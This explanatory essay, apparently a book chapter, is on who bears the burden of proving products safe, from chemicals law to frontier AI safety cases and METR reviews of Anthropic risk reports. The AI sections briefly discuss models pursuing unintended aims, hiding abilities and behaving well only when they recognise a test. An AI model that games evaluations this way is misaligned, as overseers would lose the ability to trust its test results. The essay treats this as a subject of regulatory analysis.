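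Suppose a product is worth $50 million to its maker and has a 10% chance of being harmful. A $1 million test would show whether it is harmful, and a bad result would end sales. Testing is worth 0.9 × $50 million − $1 million, or $44 million, to the company, whichever side has the burden of proof. The burden of proof changes only what the company gets if it doesn't test.

| Rule | Company doesn't test | Company tests |
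|---|---|---|
| Regulator must prove harm | $50 million | $44 million |
| Company must prove safety | 0 | $44 million |

Under the first rule, a test costs the company $6 million on average, so it sells the product untested. Under the second rule, the company tests the product. The regulator could run the test herself under the first rule, but she would need the budget to test every product on the market.

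If the company had to pay for the harm, it might test without being told to. It would test if it expected to pay more than $60 million for a harmful product, since a 10% chance of paying $60 million is an expected loss equal to the $6 million. But if the payment is due in eight years and the company discounts at 10% a year, that threshold rises to about $129 million. If only one claim in eight succeeds, as in the earlier example of action A, the company has a reason to spend $1 million on a test only if the harm exceeds $1 billion.

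Wendy Wagner, an American law professor, argued in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997) that American law required an injured person to prove that a product caused her illness, usually with research that only the manufacturer was in a position to do early. Manufacturers were fairly safe from liability if they did no research, since any they did might give her the evidence to win. To discourage this, Wagner proposed that if a manufacturer had skipped basic safety tests, courts should presume that its product caused the injury unless it could show otherwise.

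### American chemicals after 1976

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 put most of the burden of proof on the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). About 62,000 chemicals already in use could stay on sale. To order tests on one of them, the EPA generally had to show either that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that people were exposed to it on a large scale, and it often needed data on the chemical to do so.

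For a new chemical, a company had to notify the EPA 90 days before production and hand over whatever safety data it had, but it didn't have to create any. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office reported that only about 15% of these notices included any health or safety test data, and that the EPA had required testing for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 older chemicals. In 1998 the EPA reviewed the roughly 3,000 chemicals that companies made or imported in the largest amounts. It found a full set of basic toxicity tests for 7% of them and none of these tests for 43%.

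These figures fit the top row of the table well, but they don't prove that companies avoided testing because of the law. Some of the chemicals were old and apparently harmless, so a company selling one might have seen no reason to pay for tests under any rule that let it keep selling the chemical.

The act did require companies to report any evidence of a substantial risk that they obtained. In 1991 the EPA offered reduced penalties to companies that turned over studies they should already have reported, and it received thousands of them. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $16.5 million for withholding information about PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon, including a 1981 finding that it could pass from a pregnant woman to her child. A company that had never looked for such evidence would have had nothing to report and would not have broken any rule.

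When regulators have to prove harm, companies also have a reason to dispute the proof. The European Environment Agency describes how American producers of beryllium, a metal used in nuclear weapons, hired "product defence" consultants to challenge evidence that the legal exposure limit was too weak. When the industry could no longer credibly deny this, it found a new argument for delay.

### The asbestos ruling of 1991

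By 1989 there was no serious doubt that asbestos killed people. After ten years of work and a panel review of more than a hundred studies, the EPA announced a ban on nearly all asbestos products. A federal appeals court threw out most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). The Toxic Substances Control Act required the "least burdensome" measure that would give enough protection, and the court held that the EPA had neither properly examined the alternatives nor weighed the dangers of substitutes, such as brakes that might work less well.

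Latency also weakened the EPA's estimate of the ban's benefits. The agency had counted only the lives the ban would save in the following thirteen years and listed later ones as an unquantified benefit. The court objected, and thought the unquantified lives could not justify a ban that the counted ones did not. It also told the EPA to discount each life from the date of injury instead of the date of exposure. At the agency's rate of 3% a year, a mesothelioma death 40 years after exposure would then count as about 31% of a death today.

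The judges had a point about some products, for which the EPA itself estimated a cost of tens of millions of dollars per life saved. But a regulator that must find the least burdensome remedy for each use of a substance has to prove the same case many times. The EPA didn't use this power to ban another existing chemical until 2019.

Congress amended the act in 2016. The EPA no longer has to find the least burdensome measure, it can order tests more easily, and it must reach a finding about each new chemical before production starts. In 2024 it banned chrysotile, the only form of asbestos still imported, 33 years after losing in court. Requiring a finding before production also shifted the delay to companies with safe products, which now have to wait for an understaffed office. The GAO reported in 2023 that the agency was finishing fewer than a tenth of its reviews of new chemicals within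 90 days.

### No data, no market

The European Union's REACH law, in force since 2007, puts the burden of proof on companies. A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year has to register it with safety data, under an article headed "No data, no market". By the final deadline for existing substances, in 2018, companies had registered about 21,500 substances. They had earlier pre-registered some 143,000, but pre-registration was free, so the difference doesn't show how many substances the law drove off the market.

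Companies produced dossiers on a scale that the American law never achieved, but many lacked important safety information. When the European Chemicals Agency checked nearly 300 dossiers in 2018, it found such gaps in about three-quarters of them. The agency had picked many of these because it suspected gaps, so the share among all dossiers was probably lower. The gaps were possible because a registration only has to be complete, and the law tells the agency not to judge the quality of the data at that stage. Companies can generally go on selling while the agency asks for more data, so in practice access to the market depended more on submitting a dossier than on the quality of the data in it.

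California's Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, requires only a warning when evidence of safety is missing. The state lists about 900 chemicals that can cause cancer or reproductive harm. A business with ten or more employees must warn people before exposing them to one, unless it can show that the exposure poses less than a set level of risk. Private citizens can sue businesses that fail to warn.

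Some companies responded by changing their products, as Gillette did when it took a suspected carcinogen out of its correction fluid. Many others put up a warning sign. A warning costs almost nothing and a lawsuit can be very expensive, so a business has little reason to check whether its warning is true. In 2018 a judge ruled against Starbucks and other coffee sellers because they had not proved that coffee qualified for an exception, and the state exempted coffee the following year. Californians now see so many of these warnings that they can't easily tell the serious ones from the rest.

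| Law | Who produces the evidence | Strength required | If evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US act of 1976, existing chemicals | EPA | Substantial evidence of unreasonable risk, and no lighter remedy | Sale continues |
| US act of 1976, new chemicals | Company, but only what it already has | None set | Sale begins after 90 days |
| US act since 2016, new chemicals | Company, if the EPA orders tests | EPA must reach a finding | Sale waits |
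| REACH | Company | Listed tests, with few checks on quality | No legal sale |
| Proposition 65 | Company | Exposure below a set risk level | Sale continues with a warning |
| US drugs since 1962 | Company | Well-controlled trials | No sale |

### Products that nobody tests and tests that find nothing

Making companies prove safety can keep harmless products off the market. Suppose a harmless product is worth $0.8 million and the test still costs $1 million. No company will pay for the test, so the product can't be sold, and the people who would have used it go without. REACH reduces this problem by requiring fewer tests when a company makes less of a substance, with thresholds at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year. That is sensible if the possible harm grows with the amount. Governments can also pay for tests on useful products that earn little.

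The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known case that such losses are large. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), he found that American companies introduced more than 40 new drugs a year before the 1962 reform and about 16 a year after it. He estimated that patients lost as much as a 5 to 10% tax on their prescriptions would have cost them. These losses are harder for a reviewer to see than the harm from a bad drug, which newspapers report, because people who die waiting for a good drug rarely know that it existed.

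Peltzman's comparison overstates the law's effect. New drugs also became scarcer in Britain, which had no such reform at the time, although the fall there was smaller. Some of the drugs that disappeared after 1962 probably didn't work. Still, part of the loss was real, and accelerated approval is one later attempt to reduce it.

A company that has to prove safety may also choose an easy test. Say a second test costs $0.1 million but catches only one in five harmful products. The product passes 98% of the time, so this test is worth 0.98 × 50 − 0.1, or $48.9 million, to the company, compared with $44 million for the good test. A pass meets the company's burden of proof, even though it lowers the chance that the product is harmful only from 10% to about 8%.

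Auditors whom the company chooses can produce the same result. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this in Gujarat, India, where factories hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to falsely pass a factory, and the factories polluted less. This evidence is among the strongest in this area, but a smokestack's emissions are much easier to remeasure than an AI model's effect on its users.

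### Precaution on both sides

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised a more basic objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). A rule that forbids anything that might cause serious harm until somebody proves it safe also forbids the alternatives, including doing nothing, because they might cause serious harm too. Keeping AI out of colonoscopy until its late effects are known would protect doctors' skills, but inexperienced doctors, who found more growths with AI in the Norwegian trial, would miss some growths in the meantime.

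Sunstein is right that a rule treating every possible harm as decisive leads to paralysis. The laws in the table avoid this because each has a narrower trigger, such as selling more than a tonne of a substance. Regulators still have to consider what people will do instead when they restrict something. Hansen and Tickner give a good example in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites, which preserve bacon and ham, can form carcinogens in the body. But nitrites also prevent botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning, and no other preservative could fully replace them. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture ordered producers to use less nitrite and to add a form of vitamin C that blocks the harmful reaction. Residual nitrite eventually fell to a fifth of its former level, and the protection against botulism remained.

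Sunstein himself accepts a version of precaution for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. The dispute is mostly about smaller harms, where it depends partly on how often precautions guard against dangers that don't exist.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, collected 88 cases that somebody had called needless regulation, most of them from a handful of critics' books and articles, and checked each against later scientific reviews. Hansen and Tickner report in their later chapter that about a third involved real risks, such as acid rain, which damaged some high-altitude forests. In another third, the science was still unsettled. In others, no regulator had acted, the critics had looked at only one of several dangers, or the remedy had created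 new risks.

Only four cases met the definition of a regulatory false positive: the labelling of the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, extra maize planted in 1971 against a blight that didn't return, and the American swine flu vaccinations of 1976.

The swine flu case was the most harmful. After twelve soldiers fell ill with a new strain and one died, President Ford set aside $135 million to make vaccine for the whole population. About 40 million people received it, some died as a result, and the epidemic never came. One member of the advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. The committee didn't really discuss this option, although others judged privately that distribution would take too long. Their concern was reasonable, since in 1957 the flu had arrived before most of the vaccine was given.

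Of the 88 cases that critics called false alarms, only four, or less than 5%, were false alarms by Hansen and Tickner's standard. That figure measures how often these critics were right, not how often precautionary rules are false alarms, because the 88 cases are a list of complaints rather than a sample of such rules. It therefore doesn't support Hansen and Tickner's conclusion that fear of false alarms is misplaced. Counting only the cases with a fairly settled answer, roughly 29 real risks and four false alarms, raises the share to 12%.

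The definition also keeps the number low. A case counts only if a regulator acted and there is later "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the danger was absent. The false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism doesn't count, because health agencies went on recommending the vaccine even though frightened parents kept their children from having it. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the researchers used questionable criteria to call many very uncertain risks real. According to a critical opinion piece from the Cambridge Network, the researchers judged the level of confidence subjectively.

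If a substance could take 30 years to cause cancer, scientists can't be highly confident that it is harmless until long after a regulator restricts it. A mistaken restriction would therefore remain among the study's unsettled cases for decades. The study is still useful evidence against exaggerating how often alarms are baseless, since many that critics called baseless turned out to have a basis.

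### What American states ask of AI developers

California, New York and Illinois require large AI developers to have *safety frameworks*, which describe how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. California's SB 53 also requires a developer to publish a summary of its risk assessment when it releases a new frontier model, and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The developer chooses the tests, and no authority has to be satisfied with the results before the model goes on sale. The model is therefore released by default, much as a new chemical was under the 1976 Toxic Substances Control Act.

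Unlike the old chemicals law, a duty to publish makes a developer write down what it did, so outsiders can compare that with what its rivals did. But a developer that never studied its users' skills can truthfully report that it found no loss of skill. The frameworks deal with catastrophes, so they don't require such a study. The penalties are modest. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, or 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that the law covers.

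Illinois goes further with SB 315, signed in July 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. If the Gujarat experiment is any guide, the value of these audits will depend on who picks the auditors, who pays them and whether anyone repeats their work.

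### Safety cases

A stricter approach would be to require a *safety case* from the developer, a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to make the argument and may not run the platform until the regulator accepts it. Safety cases suit a technology that changes quickly, because the regulator doesn't have to write a detailed rule for each design.

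It also lets the company choose the argument. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people preparing its safety case had treated the job as paperwork. They assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, although dangerous features of its design had been there for most of that time.

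Anthropic has come closest to publishing safety cases for AI. Bowman, Misha Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

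Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight claims in its argument about *misalignment*, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. These include that the models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop most of the harm from any such misalignment. Anthropic lists ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would pass many tests.

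### What METR's reviews found

METR's reviews of these reports are the best available test of what a developer can currently show. According to the August report, the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because they thought the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

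An argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited no longer holds once those abilities improve, so the next model needs a new argument. It also doesn't help with action A, because a chatbot can make its users slightly lonelier, or a scanning tool can weaken doctors' skills, without exceptional abilities.

METR had reached a similar position on an earlier Anthropic report, from February, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate, and would probably have disagreed if it had had no other evidence. METR reports that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff because Claude had reached the top of most of the relevant tests. Even if all 16 had given the same reassuring answer, up to a sixth of a larger staff could plausibly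 have disagreed. Anthropic also counted one missing answer as a "no", which was surely a slip but is a small example of a default that treats missing evidence as evidence of safety.

METR instead based its conclusion on its own testing and on the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research. The lack of reports is fair evidence against an event that people would notice within weeks, but not against a harm that appears years later.

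How much a reviewer can see and say depends on the developer. The October review, which describes itself as "relatively lightweight", relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR had much wider access for its November work on automated research. It again agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers can't check much of the reasoning behind the wider assessment. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers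 go faster.

That may be a good reason for secrecy, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. Ajeya Cotra, who works on such investigations at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outside reviewers should publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can, partly so that others can judge the reviewers. She thinks developers' claims about losing control of AI are still too vague to verify or disprove, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on that risk even for the next few months. If she is right, a regulator who demanded a proper safety case today would get either a refusal or a document like the Nimrod's.

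### When a court can presume the missing link

After a harm appears, the burden of proof falls on the injured person. Under the European Union's new product liability directive, she must show that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. Gibson Dunn's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) describes four situations in which a court can presume part of this, unless the company proves otherwise:

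- The company fails to disclose relevant evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage.
- The product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use.
- The case is excessively difficult to prove because of its technical or scientific complexity.

The first three help her establish the defect. Complexity, the ground most likely to matter for AI, can also help her establish the cause, but she still has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely.

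These presumptions would help only a little in the earlier case of the patient whose growth was missed, where the developer had deleted its logs. If the law allowed the deletion, a court may have no ground to count the missing logs against the developer. The directive is therefore stricter with companies that hide evidence than with those that never collected any. Wendy Wagner's proposal would have covered both.

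A presumption of causation still doesn't help when an AI system slightly increases the rate of a common illness. The chatbot in the earlier example causes one in eleven of its users' cases of depression. A court might presume that it caused a particular user's depression, but the developer could cite the same figure to show that it probably didn't. That would probably rebut the presumption in every case, including the one in eleven that the chatbot did cause.

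British claimants don't have these presumptions. Under a 1987 law, they have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. The Law Commission's proposals could eventually change that law.

### What could count as proof of no late harm?

Suppose a law required companies to prove, before selling a product, that it does no harm within eight years. A chemical company might be willing to run an eight-year test. If its product will still be worth $50 million afterward, and the company discounts at 10% a year, that is worth about $20 million today. An AI developer would never run the test, because its model would be sixteen generations out of date by the end. The law would in effect ban every new model, including the harmless ones.

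Mobile phones are a mild example of this problem. Hansen and Tickner describe reviews that found phones were probably not a health hazard over less than ten years of use, but could not reach a conclusion about longer use. Most of the research had also been done on analogue phones, but people were by then buying digital ones. Proving that something is harmless is hard even for substances that don't change. At that time, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans.

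Current tests of AI models cannot supply the proof either. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and explains where each falls short. All three methods examine what a model does, but a late harm may consist of what happens to people afterwards.

A developer could realistically support narrower claims, each of which leaves something open.

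| Claim at release | Possible evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Users keep their skills | Regular tests without the tool, against a comparison group | Losses slower than the trial |
| The effects end when the model is withdrawn | A trial that takes the tool away and measures recovery | Copies and programs that stay in use |
| The model behaves like earlier ones with a longer record | The same requests put to old and new models | New abilities and new uses |
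| Somebody would notice a late harm | Logs by version, archived models and unexposed people | Harms that nobody records |

The third claim has a counterpart in chemistry called *read-across*, in which a company uses data on one substance to argue that a similar one is safe. REACH allows it, but the European Chemicals Agency has often rejected it because the company had not shown that the similarity mattered. Anthropic argues similarly when it cites experience with its earlier models as a reason to think that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in the new ones. That experience is legitimate evidence, but it is limited for late harm because the earlier models have a record of only a few years.

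Since none of these claims is proof, an authority could approve a model for a limited time and make the developer keep producing evidence. Suppose the earlier product, worth $50 million, earns $5 million a year for ten years, and the $1 million test takes three years. The authority lets the company sell at once but ends the approval after three years unless the test shows that the product is safe. Without the test, the company earns $15 million. With it, the company can expect 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 15 − 1, or $45.5 million, so it runs the test, and customers don't have to wait for the product. But if the product is unsafe, it can do harm for three years before the approval ends.

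For AI, the condition would have to apply to the developer instead of the model, because few models are still on sale after three years. A developer that failed to deliver the promised study of its 2027 model would lose permission to release its 2030 model.

The developer must also believe that the authority will carry out the threat. The EU's 2009 pesticide law limited a new active ingredient's first approval to ten years, but authorities have repeatedly extended expiring approvals because their own reviews were late. In the example, the company would skip the test only if it thought its chance of an extension without one was above 87%. A developer whose model millions of people use every day might well think its chance is that high.
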